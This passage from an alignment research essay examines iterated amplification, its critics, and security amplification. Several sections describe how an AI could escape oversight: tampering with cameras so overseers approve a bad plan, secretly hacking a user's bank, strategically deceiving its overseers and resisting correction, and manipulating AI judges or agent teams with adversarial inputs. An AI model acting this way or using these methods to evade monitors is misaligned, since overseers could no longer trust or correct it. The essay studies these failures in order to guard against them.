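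4. A proof that the amplified system is aligned would therefore probably apply to other designs too. Developers might as well use a simpler design, with fewer rounds of copying in which to make mistakes.

Langlois added that if the scheme ends in an AI aligned with H, every AI along the way must contain some trace of H's values. If developers could prove that distillation preserves those values, they could probably extract the values from H directly and train a powerful AI on them.

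One reply was that the first AI should learn corrigibility from H, not H's values, and that a later, more capable AI can learn the user's values. Langlois answered that the argument works just as well for corrigibility, since developers could distill corrigibility directly from H.

In iterated amplification, distillation starts from a powerful agent that is already aligned and produces a faster one. According to another, more damaging reply, developers could indeed "skip the amplification process and jump straight to the goal" if distillation worked without the powerful agent, but Langlois hadn't shown that it would. A method may work only because a more capable overseer is checking the results, and H alone can't be that overseer for an AI much smarter than H. Langlois's point about the rules is harder to answer, since a stronger overseer doesn't tell H which ways of combining the copies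 are safe.

Another commenter in the thread thought a scheme that looks safe but has unsolved problems might make the world more dangerous. People are less likely to use a design that is obviously unsafe. Iterated amplification looks plausibly safe even if nobody knows how to protect the overseer from adversarial inputs, and a government trying to win a war might consider that problem too obscure to worry about.

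### Later versions of the charge

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made a broader version of the complaint in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He asked whether each of about a dozen research plans would solve what he considered a central problem, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly start to work far outside the situations it trained on but its alignment doesn't. He thought that most of the plans assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. He didn't discuss iterated amplification by name, and he warned that most of the conversations in the post were imaginary and probably misrepresented people's views.

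Among Soares's examples, Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services in place of one general AI is close to Christiano's scheme. Soares expected that either the services would lack the core of intelligence and wouldn't matter, or one of them would contain a general AI, along with the whole alignment problem. In his composition argument, Yudkowsky similarly holds that a group would be either too weak or capable in a way its members can't control.

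The other example is eliciting latent knowledge, a later project of Christiano's that aims to train a second system to report what an AI knows. Soares thought that after a sharp left turn, the AI's new concepts might be too strange for the reporting system to interpret. If the reporting system became just as capable as the AI, developers would have to keep it honest too, which is the problem they started with.

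Soares's version depends on capabilities growing suddenly and from a source other than training. He compared this to how modern people get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks, with no matching change in their genes. If AIs instead improve mostly through training and in small steps, an overseer from the previous round could be nearly as capable as the new AI, or more capable with amplification, and his objection would have much less force against Christiano's scheme.

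More recent writers have described similar difficulties without discussing iterated amplification. The 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that one of the main difficulties is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, because developers then have no reliable answers to check their methods against.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies a similar worry to the plan of having AI agents do alignment research. Training would tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents might also make mistakes unlike human ones and propose solutions that rest on arguments people can't evaluate. The paper concludes that developers would first have to train agents to do poorly defined, hard-to-check work reliably, which is much of what they wanted the agents' help with.

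It also warns that AIs with the same weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than a group of people would. An amplified group consists mostly of copies of one model, so asking ten copies the same question may give much less protection against error than asking ten people.

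## The case that dividing the problem is progress

Christiano granted most of the difficulties in Yudkowsky's 2018 memo but saw no reason to think they added up to the original problem. He thought they were difficult only in the sense that somebody still had to make progress on them, and he saw no sign that they were difficult in the way P versus NP is.

His evidence was his own sense of "making continuous significant progress rather than being stuck". This is weak evidence, because people can make steady progress for years towards something impossible. His replies to the memo and his other posts contain four better arguments.

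### An overseer smarter than the AI

Yudkowsky illustrated the X-and-only-X problem with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program, confirm that it solves cubes and count its moves. It is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as manipulate the computer's memory to give off mobile phone signals.

Christiano planned to solve this in two steps. First, an overseer would have to recognise when an AI had chosen an action to cause an unwanted effect. He wanted the overseer to be smarter than the AI and to have some view of its thinking, perhaps through a second model that shares the AI's weights and is trained to explain its choices. Developers would then apply the worst-case techniques from his February 2018 post, which also need an overseer smarter than the AI.

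Iterated amplification has a stronger party check a weaker one, which should be easier than having a person check an AI smarter than they are.

Building the overseer from copies of the previous AI isn't circular, because that AI exists before its successor, but it helps only if every earlier round worked. Some of the difficulty has therefore moved into amplification, the part of the problem that Christiano said in 2017 he knew least about.

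A smarter overseer may also lack information that the AI has. In 2021 Christiano described how this could defeat iterated amplification:

1. An AI learns how the physical world works by training on a huge number of videos. It can then predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running.
2. The search that produced this knowledge took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous for the AI to remember.
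3. A group of copies therefore can't divide the search into pieces and repeat it.
4. The AI finds a plan that tampers with the cameras in a way that only the unseen events would reveal. The group sees a good outcome and approves.

Developers could refuse to use the AI's knowledge, but then their system would lose out to competitors that used it. Christiano never claimed that this was the likely outcome. He wanted a method with no plausible way of failing, and this was a plausible way to fail. A smarter overseer makes informed oversight easier, but that doesn't show it is possible.

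### Problems that other approaches share

Christiano also argued that the worst difficulties aren't specific to his scheme, because anyone who trains powerful systems with machine learning has to learn which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. They also have to stop "optimization daemons", unwanted goal-seeking processes that training can produce inside a system, and they face the X-and-only-X problem. Christiano thought that MIRI's alternative, a mathematical theory of how agents should reason, would help a little with these problems, but would avoid them only if developers gave up large-scale machine learning. If he was right, work on the subproblems is useful even if nobody builds iterated amplification.

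Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that a team building a less safe AI could optimise for whatever it could test, while a team that wanted a safe one would have to solve new basic problems. He didn't consider them unsolvable, but he thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would add two years to development. Because Christiano doesn't rely on exact copies of people, his scheme doesn't escape the X-and-only-X problem, but he can say it is no worse off than its rivals.

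Other researchers have divided alignment in similar ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits it into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training a system to earn that reward, and explains how solving a set of known safety problems could then solve the whole problem. Hubinger compared 11 proposals on the same four components. Two are outer alignment, whether the training objective is the right one, and inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues it. These correspond roughly to informed oversight and faithful distillation. The other two concern cost and performance.

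This similarity is only modest support. Hubinger chose the four components and then applied them to every proposal, so they were bound to fit each one somehow. He also considered only proposals that use current machine learning, the condition Christiano's argument assumes.

Even a subproblem that nobody can avoid may be as hard as the whole problem, and some of Christiano's subproblems can be avoided. Only developers who use amplification or something like it need to know whether people can divide any hard question into small pieces, and whether doing so makes bad inputs harder to find. If amplification failed, much of the work on those two questions would have no other use.

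### Smaller claims are easier to test

Christiano gave a more general defence of dividing problems in his post on security amplification. He regarded security as one aspect of capability and expected the same mechanism to improve both. He still treated them as separate problems, because one might be solvable and the other not. He thought it good practice to split a strong claim into weaker ones, even if researchers would afterwards have to prove "a completely new theorem that generalizes all of them". Working on the weaker claims first lets researchers find and fix some of the difficulties before facing them all together.

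For security amplification, he said that researchers should aim to convince themselves that it works or find an obstruction, meaning a type of weakness that one round of amplification doesn't make significantly harder to exploit. Either result would be informative. People could also play the AI copies in experiments, so this research could start before powerful AI existed.

The forum post *My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues that dividing a problem can save a lot of effort because the options for each part add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a problem has three parts, each with ten candidate solutions. Researchers who can test each part separately have 30 candidates to examine. If they can test only complete solutions, they have 1,000. With six parts, the numbers are 60 and a million.

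The saving depends on being able to judge a solution to one part without knowing how the others will turn out. Yudkowsky complained that every choice Christiano made to answer one objection strengthened another. If he is right, the options still multiply across the parts, and dividing the problem saves little.

Other alignment researchers have raised the same doubt about dividing problems in general. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) recounts a conversation in which one person suggests that large groups can do big things only by splitting the work into parts that need little contact with each other. The other replies that this is fine if you already have a good way to split it. The post calls this difficulty "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that how a problem can be divided depends on the problem, and researchers have to discover it.

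John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the strongest version of this complaint in a 2022 post. He was criticizing schemes like Christiano's, in which people or AIs divide up a question, but his reasons also apply to research. He thinks that such schemes need the large majority of real problems to be divisible, and that anyone who has worked at a company knows they aren't. He argued that a business owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. He admitted that the post was a deliberately one-sided rant and harsher than his considered view.

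An engineer who joined the discussion explained why this happens. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm that someone else is writing. If the ten engineers were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time, the project would fail.

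Iterated amplification shows a hint of the same thing. To solve an oversight problem, Christiano suggested changing how developers train the AI, so that it shares its weights with a model that explains its actions. A team that worked only on oversight and took the training method as fixed couldn't have made that suggestion.

One forum commenter proposed a stricter rule for alignment research, that each subproblem should involve only one or a few parts of the system so that separate teams could work without interfering with each other. Christiano's division fits this rule poorly because informed oversight alone involves the amplified group, the AI in training and whatever explains one to the other.

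Another commenter replied that a division can be useful without being so neat, and gave the example of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant, the MIRI researcher who led that work, started with a list of properties a good method should have. He found systems with one property each, then systems with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no separate part for each property. This is close to what Christiano said about weaker claims and a new theorem. The example supports dividing the problem to learn about it, but does not show that separate solutions will fit together.

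### Proposals that critics can refute

At the end of his memo, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that alignment researchers should already have a workable scheme. He couldn't name any MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. He thought a sane researcher would have ideas that solved some problems, created others and left most untouched, along with "a map with what you think are the big unsolved areas clearly marked".

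Christiano had drawn such a map, and had offered money to anyone who could show that one of the marked areas was impassable. Yudkowsky could approve of this way of doing research and still press his charge about whether one scheme would work, since a map can mark every unsolved area accurately and still show no route through them. Yudkowsky added that nobody knew what further insights might bring. Christiano replied that no one was claiming to be done, and that the main question was which directions were most promising.

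Naming the unsolved parts helps only if critics can use them to refute the proposal. Christiano made such refutation the centre of his method, which he explained in 2021. He thinks of a way to train an aligned AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI becomes "egregiously misaligned", meaning that it strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes or abandons the proposal. Otherwise, he fills in more details, since a more precise proposal is easier to attack.

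By then Christiano had applied this to his own work. Training on human ratings failed because an AI could deceive its raters. Iterated amplification was meant to fix that, but it failed in the story about unseen events. Imitative generalization was meant to fix iterated amplification. In this approach, developers search for a way of understanding the world that people can follow and that also makes accurate predictions. Christiano then found a story in which at least the simplest version of this failed too. He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy for which he could tell no such story. If there was none, he hoped to learn which simple situations make misalignment seem unavoidable.

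This record is good evidence that his proposals can fail visibly, but it is less clear that they were converging on a solution. Each new method answered the story that had defeated the last one, which we would expect whether he was solving the problem or only moving it.

The method is also strict and may rule out too much. ARC, the Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded in 2021, acknowledges that a researcher who rejects methods on paper may miss ones that would work by exploiting the structure of real AI models. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments mattered, and he favoured doing theory and experiments in parallel.

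He also admitted that a "plausible story" is a vague standard, but pointed out that modern cryptography began in much the same way. Its founders imagined how someone might learn part of a secret, and only gradually turned these stories into exact definitions.

### What makes a reduction useful

Computer scientists often solve a problem by reducing it to another, which means showing that a solution to the second would provide a solution to the first. Cryptographers use reductions to argue that a system is secure. They prove that anyone who broke it could also do something most experts think is infeasible, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, so the system is secure if the experts are right.

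Cryptographers want the task in their assumption to be hard, while Christiano wants his subproblems to be solvable. Cryptographers also prove that a system is secure if their assumption holds, whereas Christiano's induction is an informal argument that leaves terms such as "aligned" undefined. But both replace a claim about a whole system with claims about something else, and both can go wrong if the replacement is no better than the original.

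Naor tells a story about this in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). Alice has invented a way of signing digital messages, and Bob asks her what assumption makes it secure. Her method uses a new mathematical function and a new way of compressing messages. She assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages still can't forge a signature on another. Bob has reason to doubt that the new parts are any good, but he is more bothered that Alice's assumption may be no weaker than the claim that her signatures are secure, in which case she has proved nothing.

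In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) worried that many recent assumptions were hard to separate from the systems they were supposed to support. Their main rule is that an assumption should be independent of the system that uses it. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano has the same form. To answer it, Christiano needs to show that "developers can train a trustworthy copy" is a weaker claim than "developers can build an aligned AI".

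Naor also requires that people be able to show that a false assumption is false. For factoring this is fairly simple. Someone publishes a large number, and anyone who claims to have factored it gives the two primes, which everybody can check by multiplying them. This is harder when an assumption fails only rarely. If one number in a million were easy to factor, a single published number would almost certainly be a hard one, and nobody would discover the weakness. Naor solved this with a short challenge that represents a very large collection of numbers, which almost certainly includes some easy ones.

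An AI that behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion raises the same difficulty, and alignment researchers have no equivalent of Naor's short challenge. If they test a million random inputs and find nothing, they have learned very little about that AI.

Naor graded assumptions by how easily someone could check a refutation, but some didn't fit any grade. One of these is that any program that can produce a certain pair of numbers must "know" the secret exponent behind them. This is hard to refute because it isn't clear how to show that a program lacks the knowledge. Informed oversight may have a similar weakness, since it also depends on what a system knows.

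Goldreich argued in *On Cryptographic Assumptions* that researchers should never claim a secure design without naming the assumption behind it. He described the field as a network of implications, in which a result sometimes needs several assumptions at once. Christiano's result also needs several. Iterated amplification produces a capable aligned AI, assuming that the first AI is aligned, that people can divide hard questions, that the group of copies stays aligned and resists adversarial inputs, that the group can judge the AI in training, and that the trained AI stays aligned on unfamiliar inputs.

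A careful list of assumptions can also make people too confident. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, warned that the usual way of reading security proofs may lead to unwarranted trust, partly because breaking one system gives people reason to doubt the others. He thought the approach was still sound if cryptographers chose their assumptions carefully.

Reductions can also make a problem harder. A commenter on an alignment forum gave the example of a developer building an online booking calendar who decides that users must always see up-to-date bookings and always be able to reach the system, even when their connection fails. No system spread over several computers can guarantee both, so the developer has reduced an ordinary task to an impossible one. Christiano's demand for a worst-case guarantee might be a similar mistake if a less strict standard would keep people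 safe.

Together, these comparisons suggest four criteria for whether dividing the alignment problem is progress:

1. The subproblems are jointly sufficient. If researchers solved all of them, the result would be an AI that is both capable and aligned, with no further assumption needed to combine the solutions.
2. Each subproblem is easier or better specified than the whole. Researchers can say more exactly what would count as solving it, or they have methods that already work on part of it.
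3. No subproblem presupposes the whole. Researchers can solve each one without already having a powerful aligned AI.
4. Work on the subproblems can fail visibly. Some experiment or argument could convince the scheme's supporters that a subproblem is impossible, and researchers can find this out before a failure does serious harm.

Other approaches share the same subproblems, which makes the work less likely to be wasted. But this isn't one of the criteria, because Alice's assumption would be no better if every other cryptographer needed it too.

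Christiano's other arguments mostly concern the second and fourth criteria. He argues that a smarter overseer makes some subproblems easier and that smaller claims are easier to specify and test, and he invited people to refute them. Yudkowsky's main objections concern the first and third criteria. If aligned copies can form an unaligned group, aligning each copy isn't enough, and if only a trustworthy powerful AI can make the copies, the scheme assumes what it is meant to achieve. This difference in focus partly explains why each could accept so many of the other's points without changing his mind.

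## Whether dividing work among copies protects against adversarial inputs

Some inputs would make almost any person behave badly, and an AI that learns to imitate a person inherits the weakness. Christiano was especially worried about systems that search hard for whatever a person would approve of most. He expected such a search to find terrible proposals that the person would rate as excellent because of flaws in their judgement.

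Asking more copies doesn't protect against adversarial inputs. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million a copy of himself feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group can outvote that copy, because the others are having a normal day. This is reliability amplification, which lowers the probability that an aligned system fails by chance. But if a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the group, it will persuade every other copy that reads it. Security amplification has to deal with this case.

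### Multiplying the difficulty of an attack

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. He considers this more meaningful than the share of inputs that are bad, because a bad input does no damage if nobody finds it.

Each round of security amplification has to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. Suppose an attacker needs one hour to find one for the first system. If each round adds an hour, the attacker needs 31 hours after 30 rounds. If each round doubles the time, the attacker needs 2^30 hours, or about 122,000 years. Developers can run only a limited number of rounds, so adding a constant amount each time would not make a system safe against a determined attacker.

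Doubling helps little if the first system fails on ordinary inputs. Christiano thought people were secure enough to start from because other people can't reliably exploit them. If security amplification worked, developers could use a weak but aligned system to judge the results of a very large search without the search finding a flaw in the judge. Amplification still would not remove the weaknesses that training adds.

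### A phrase that no copy reads

In his post on security amplification, Christiano imagines an AI that fails badly whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". A group of copies that became capable enough might eventually discover the phrase and avoid it. But Christiano also wanted to protect weak systems, even from attackers smarter than the defenders, so the method has to work without anyone finding out what the weakness is.

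Meta-execution is his attempt at this. Copies send each other messages that contain text and pointers to other messages. A copy can pass on a pointer without looking at what it points to. It can also open a message, start another copy and ask it a question, or send back an answer. At any moment, each copy sees only a few messages.

A group could handle a sentence containing the dangerous phrase like this:

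1. A copy receives a message that describes "the string with this list of characters", with a pointer in place of the characters.
2. It has other copies group the characters into words. One copy reads each word and answers questions about it.
3. More copies work out how the words fit together. They might record that a person "does not satisfy property Z", and that Z means "is currently doing W", where W points to the copy that read "solitaire".
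4. The copies that decide how to reply ask questions about this structure and never see the original sentence.

The group can now use the meaning of the sentence, although no copy has read the three words together.

A copy might still think of the phrase by itself, so Christiano wanted the copies to vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to design a situation in which copies that are trying to be unpredictable will probably produce the phrase anyway, which Christiano thought was quite a bit harder than just writing it. Random wording wouldn't help if the dangerous phrase were something common, such as "one more". In that case he would give up, because the starting system wasn't secure enough.

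Reading every message word by word would take an enormous amount of work. Iteration spreads out that work, since one round can divide a thousand-word message into sentences and another can divide sentences into words. Christiano admitted that he couldn't argue convincingly that any of this would work. He was only trying to show that a magic phrase isn't an obvious obstruction.

### An argument that survives every check

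Hiding individual words doesn't help if an argument's meaning is dangerous. Christiano worried that AIs much smarter than people might produce "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which change people's minds without giving them a good reason. In the worst case, such arguments could persuade people of almost anything.

He suggested a way to tell whether an argument deserves to persuade someone. If you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, judge it correctly and end up believing X, you might as well believe X now. But if you learned exactly how you would judge the argument and still didn't think it should persuade you, something must be wrong with your judgement.

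Under meta-execution, the copies would apply this test piece by piece. One copy checks whether a conclusion follows from two premises, without reading the full text of either. Another checks whether the listed steps justify being persuaded. If a step contains a trick, a later round can divide it into smaller steps.

An attacker could also mislead the copies that review the steps. The attacker might write an argument that persuades one copy, whose evaluation then looks sound to a second copy, whose review looks sound to a third, and so on without end. Christiano called this a fixed point, the mathematical term for something that a process leaves unchanged.

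A fixed point would limit how secure the system could become. If an attacker could find one in 1,000 hours, a system that started at one hour of security and doubled it every round would reach that limit after ten rounds, and the other 20 rounds in the earlier example would add no security.

Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also thought that if an argument still seems convincing after every check, that is a fairly strong sign that it is convincing for reasons people would endorse. This is reassuring only if the checks can expose the error, and copies that share a mistaken intuition may repeat the mistake in each review.

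He had also considered intuitions that may let a person answer a question in 20 seconds without being able to explain the answer or divide it into smaller steps. A thought experiment about torture, for example, might upset someone so much that they answer irrationally. The group could ask about many variants of the case and treat each reaction as only one piece of evidence. This would catch problems with a particular wording, but not an intuition that is wrong in every version.

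### Small questions and simple attacks

Christiano later gave a more exact reason to hope that division helps. He called questions that are too simple to divide further "foundational". If the simplest attack on a person is more complicated than any foundational question, the group can keep dividing its work until every piece is too simple to contain an attack.

To make this precise, he needed a measure of complexity. He imagined a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random in many different ways. Half of the time, the person takes another random question and picks one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability of producing question Q, its complexity is

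k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits.

A sub-question becomes simpler, meaning more probable, than its parent question if many different questions lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up when asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose a person uses this method half the time and then chooses one of 16 sub-questions at random. Each sub-question then gets at least 1/32 of the probability of each question that leads to it, so it is guaranteed to be simpler only if it has more than 32 equally likely parents. To meet that condition, it has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

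Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected that researchers could find a better one, but he used it to estimate how simple the foundational questions need to be. One person writing a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. If they concentrate on suspicious questions, he guessed, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. That would make it practical to check whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10^30.

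In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (William_S) calculated that between 10^8 and 10^30 possible inputs is roughly what 10 to 38 words of typical English allow, or 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey. He called a person who works under this limit a low-bandwidth overseer, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as time allows.

Saunders pointed out that with so few possible inputs, developers could record what H does with each one and replace H with the resulting table. Anyone who thinks a group of such tables couldn't do a task should therefore doubt that a group of low-bandwidth overseers could.

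### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Langlois won his prize for arguing that the whole group can be open to attack even if no single copy is. Meta-execution is Turing complete in principle, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right input and enough time and memory. One message could hold the data, another could track the current position in it, and the copies could follow the rules for updating both.

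His argument in *Prize for probable problems* has four steps:

1. A group that can answer a wide range of questions will probably be Turing complete, because systems tend to become so even when nobody intends it.
2. Some input will then make the group run a program that the attacker has chosen, up to the limit of its resources.
3. Running a program that somebody hid in a question is probably not what an aligned system should do.
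4. Each copy does only one small, harmless step, so limiting what copies see doesn't prevent this.

Langlois suspected that people are also approximately Turing complete, and that some sequence of inputs could make a person carry out almost any computation.

The argument shows that dangerous inputs probably exist, but not how hard they are to find. It also doesn't show that running an attacker's program gives the attacker control. A translator can translate an order without obeying it, and a group of copies might work out what a program does and report the result without acting on it. Security amplification would still make sense if it made attacks that do take control much harder to find.

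Langlois's comment included Saunders's answer to this. If developers accept that dangerous inputs exist and hope that they are rare, the group should at least notice them when they arrive, which is harder when each copy sees only a small part of the input. For example, somebody might send the group a hundred instructions that together reveal a password. A person who read all of them would see the purpose, but a copy that read only one would have no reason to object. Making each copy more secure in this way may therefore make the group less secure.

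In Saunders's account, wide views have a different problem because a corrupted copy can pass the corruption on to others, and larger groups are more likely to contain a corrupted copy. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted, a group of a million has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupted copy.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised the same concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It considered iterated amplification by imitation less exposed than schemes that reward an AI for pleasing an overseer, because the copies have a reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. But one bad answer could still "infect" the rest of the questions.

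Christiano agreed that a group of corrigible copies need not be corrigible. In his example, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and another asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues its guess about the user's values as though the guess were certain. He preferred a single question about what to do given only a best guess at those values, because a good answer might be to check with the user.

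Whoever divides a task has to recognise differences like this, and Christiano didn't think that being sensible would be enough. He expected the scheme to work only if researchers made progress on understanding which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible. This theoretical question remains even if every copy is secure, because it concerns the whole group.

### What small pieces leave out

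When each copy sees only a small part of the input, the group also loses some skills. Wei Dai gave the example of translators, who can't divide what they know into small steps and can apply it only to a whole sentence in its context.

Christiano accepted this in "Universality and security amplification". He proposed dividing the work anyway and letting the group lose some abilities. It might know no French, for example, and only be able to suggest looking in a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hoped it would still be universal, meaning that enough copies of it could become arbitrarily smart. They could then learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators.

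Christiano had also tried a game in which two players argue about what is in a picture, and the judge can look at only one pixel if they still disagree. After three rounds he thought an honest player could win quite easily, which suggested to him that an amplified group could recognise pictures without any copy seeing a whole one. Three rounds are little evidence, and such a group would recognise a cat very differently from a person. Saunders thought that a group whose copies each see so little would no longer learn from people how to reason. Instead, people would have to work out explicit ways of reasoning for the AI to learn.

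Wei Dai's most serious point was that corrigibility may be like translation:

1. People who try to be helpful use a great deal of knowledge about what others mean and want, and how to balance different considerations. They can't put most of it into words.
2. A copy that sees only a small piece can't use this knowledge. It will take requests too literally and miss ambiguities without realising it.
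3. The group could later learn the missing knowledge from people outside it. But if it learns in large pieces, its questions might corrupt those people, and it would then learn from their corrupted answers.
4. If it learns in small pieces, it loses the same knowledge again.

He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he saw no clear way to do it. He also wondered why anyone would use an amplified group to learn corrigibility from outside, when its members contribute only literal-minded steps and an ordinary machine learning system could learn it directly.

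Christiano thought most of these failures would be mistakes of competence, not of corrigibility. Wei Dai had described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano replied that this AI would be incorrigible only if it kept the hack secret to avoid being corrected. He expected a competent system to avoid the mistake, and thought one that made it would still be corrigible enough to improve. This answers the bank example, but the AI still needs to understand enough to recognise when it is taking control away from the user, and Wei Dai's point is that small pieces of the work may not provide that understanding.

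Their discussion also showed how easily people misread instructions. Saunders and Wei Dai both misunderstood Christiano's example about the user's values, even though they had his whole post, and Christiano admitted that he had been "sloppy". A low-bandwidth copy would see only a few words.

One comment ruled out some of Christiano's arguments for security amplification and led him to lower his goals for it. The lower goal is probably the impoverished overseer, since that approach doesn't try to preserve everything a person can do. Christiano then relied on the group being able to recover what it needs from outside, but Wei Dai doubted that it could do this safely.

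### What recent measurements show

The studies closest to this question test whether repeated checking protects an AI judge and whether a larger team of cooperating models is harder to mislead. Meta-execution depends on both, but the studies don't test it directly.

An amplified group has to judge the work of the model it trains, so weaknesses in AI judges matter directly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that attackers could manipulate them both when they scored a single answer and when they compared two. The judges' resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

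*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges usually gave the same verdict when asked again but often reversed it when someone challenged them in conversation, especially someone who claimed authority. The reversals made the judges agree less with human preferences. This matches Christiano's distinction between reliability and security. Asking a judge the same question ten times would make it look dependable but wouldn't show whether a persuasive opponent could change its verdict.

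Teams of models have not been clearly safer than single models. *TAMAS* (2025) found that teams share their members' weaknesses and add new ones. A little misleading content in a tool's output or another model's reply was enough to derail a task. Some models flagged a request as malicious and then carried it out, so detecting an attack protects the system only if the work then stops.

Larger teams did worse in one experiment and slightly better in another. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) put one hostile member in teams that solved programming problems by discussion. Accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.31 as the teams grew from three members to six, and it also fell with more rounds of discussion. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), attacks succeeded slightly less often when more models worked on the same subtask and the system combined their answers. Using more varied models also helped.

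The difference may come from how the members interact. Members who discuss a problem can spread a bad idea, but each has less influence when a system combines their separate answers. Both experiments used hostile members, whereas security amplification mainly concerns hostile inputs to well-meaning copies. The benefit of variety is also a bad sign for iterated amplification, because its groups are mostly copies of one model.

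*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws and Lazou, 2026) studies teams of models that divide work in a way closer to Christiano's. Each model does part of a task and passes on the rest, so no model sees the whole process. A single hostile member could make every task fail in the worst case, or increase the text the models processed by up to 7.7 times. The paper's remedy was a tamper-proof record of every action and an auditor that reads it. This supports Saunders's concern, since the defence gives the auditor the complete view that dividing the work took away. An attacker could then try to mislead the auditor.

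The best support for Christiano comes from research on giving a model more computation while it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reported early evidence that this makes models harder to attack, even without training against the attacks. It also reported that making the original training run larger had helped little, if at all. An amplified group also spends more computation on each answer. But a single model given more computation still processes the whole input, so the result doesn't show that limiting each copy to a small part of the input helps.

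*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation did little for models with only light defensive training, unless the attacker was limited to smaller changes to the input images. Its explanation was that thinking helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Both points fit Christiano's view that security amplification would need a fairly secure starting system and would work by breaking an unfamiliar question into familiar pieces.

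*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) used a measure like Christiano's, the amount of computation an attacker needs. Breaking larger models took 20 times as much computation as breaking smaller ones with one kind of attack, but only 2.8 times as much with another, and attackers eventually succeeded about as often against both. Because an attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, a large gain against one method may add little protection. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found a more encouraging trend for training against attacks, in which larger models reached a fixed level of resistance with a smaller share of their original training computation. However, that is a different defence from dividing the work.

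An older example shows that amplification by search has limits. The Go program KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a fast network with a slow search. FAR.AI reported in 2023 that researchers had used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation to train an opponent that beat a superhuman version of it 97 per cent of the time. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked at up to 10 million search steps. Each step used the same network, with the same weakness, and took the whole board as input.

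### An experiment that would settle it

Christiano suggested a test in which people play the copies. Researchers would choose a simple idea and see whether the group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an opponent tries to bring it up. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic.

Researchers could test this by planting a hidden weakness, much like the magic phrase, in an AI model and comparing four ways of using the model. Each would get the same total computation, because extra computation may help on its own.

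| System | What each copy sees | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One copy that thinks for a long time | The whole input | The starting point |
| Many copies that vote | The whole input | Whether repetition helps |
| A group that divides the work | Anything it asks to read | Whether division helps |
| Meta-execution, with a vote on each small question | One small piece | Whether narrow views help |

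Attackers would know how each system works and have equal budgets. Researchers would record how much computation it took to make each system fail half the time. The tasks should have answers that a program can check, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI judges are unreliable at deciding whether an attack succeeded.

Researchers would then distill each group into a new model and repeat the test for several rounds. If attacking the first system takes one unit of effort, doubling the effort each round would raise it to 32 units after five rounds, while adding one unit each round would raise it to only six. Christiano needs the effort to multiply, as in the first case. If it stopped rising, the attackers might have found a fixed point or a weakness introduced by distillation. Testing each group before distillation and the new model afterward would show which.

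Some attacks may take several rounds to work. One contributor to the prize thread suggested that an attacker could give an early system slightly distorted ideas that become dangerous only when a much more capable successor acts on them. Researchers could plant such an idea in the first round and look for its effects in the fifth.

Researchers could test Saunders's trade-off by splitting harmful requests into many pieces and measuring how often the group refuses them, with and without one copy that can read everything. If that copy catches many more of the requests but is also much easier to corrupt, limiting what each copy sees only exchanges one weakness for another. Researchers should also record how often each system misunderstands ordinary requests, since Wei Dai expects this to happen more often as the pieces get smaller.

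## Whether an overseer can know what the AI it trains knows

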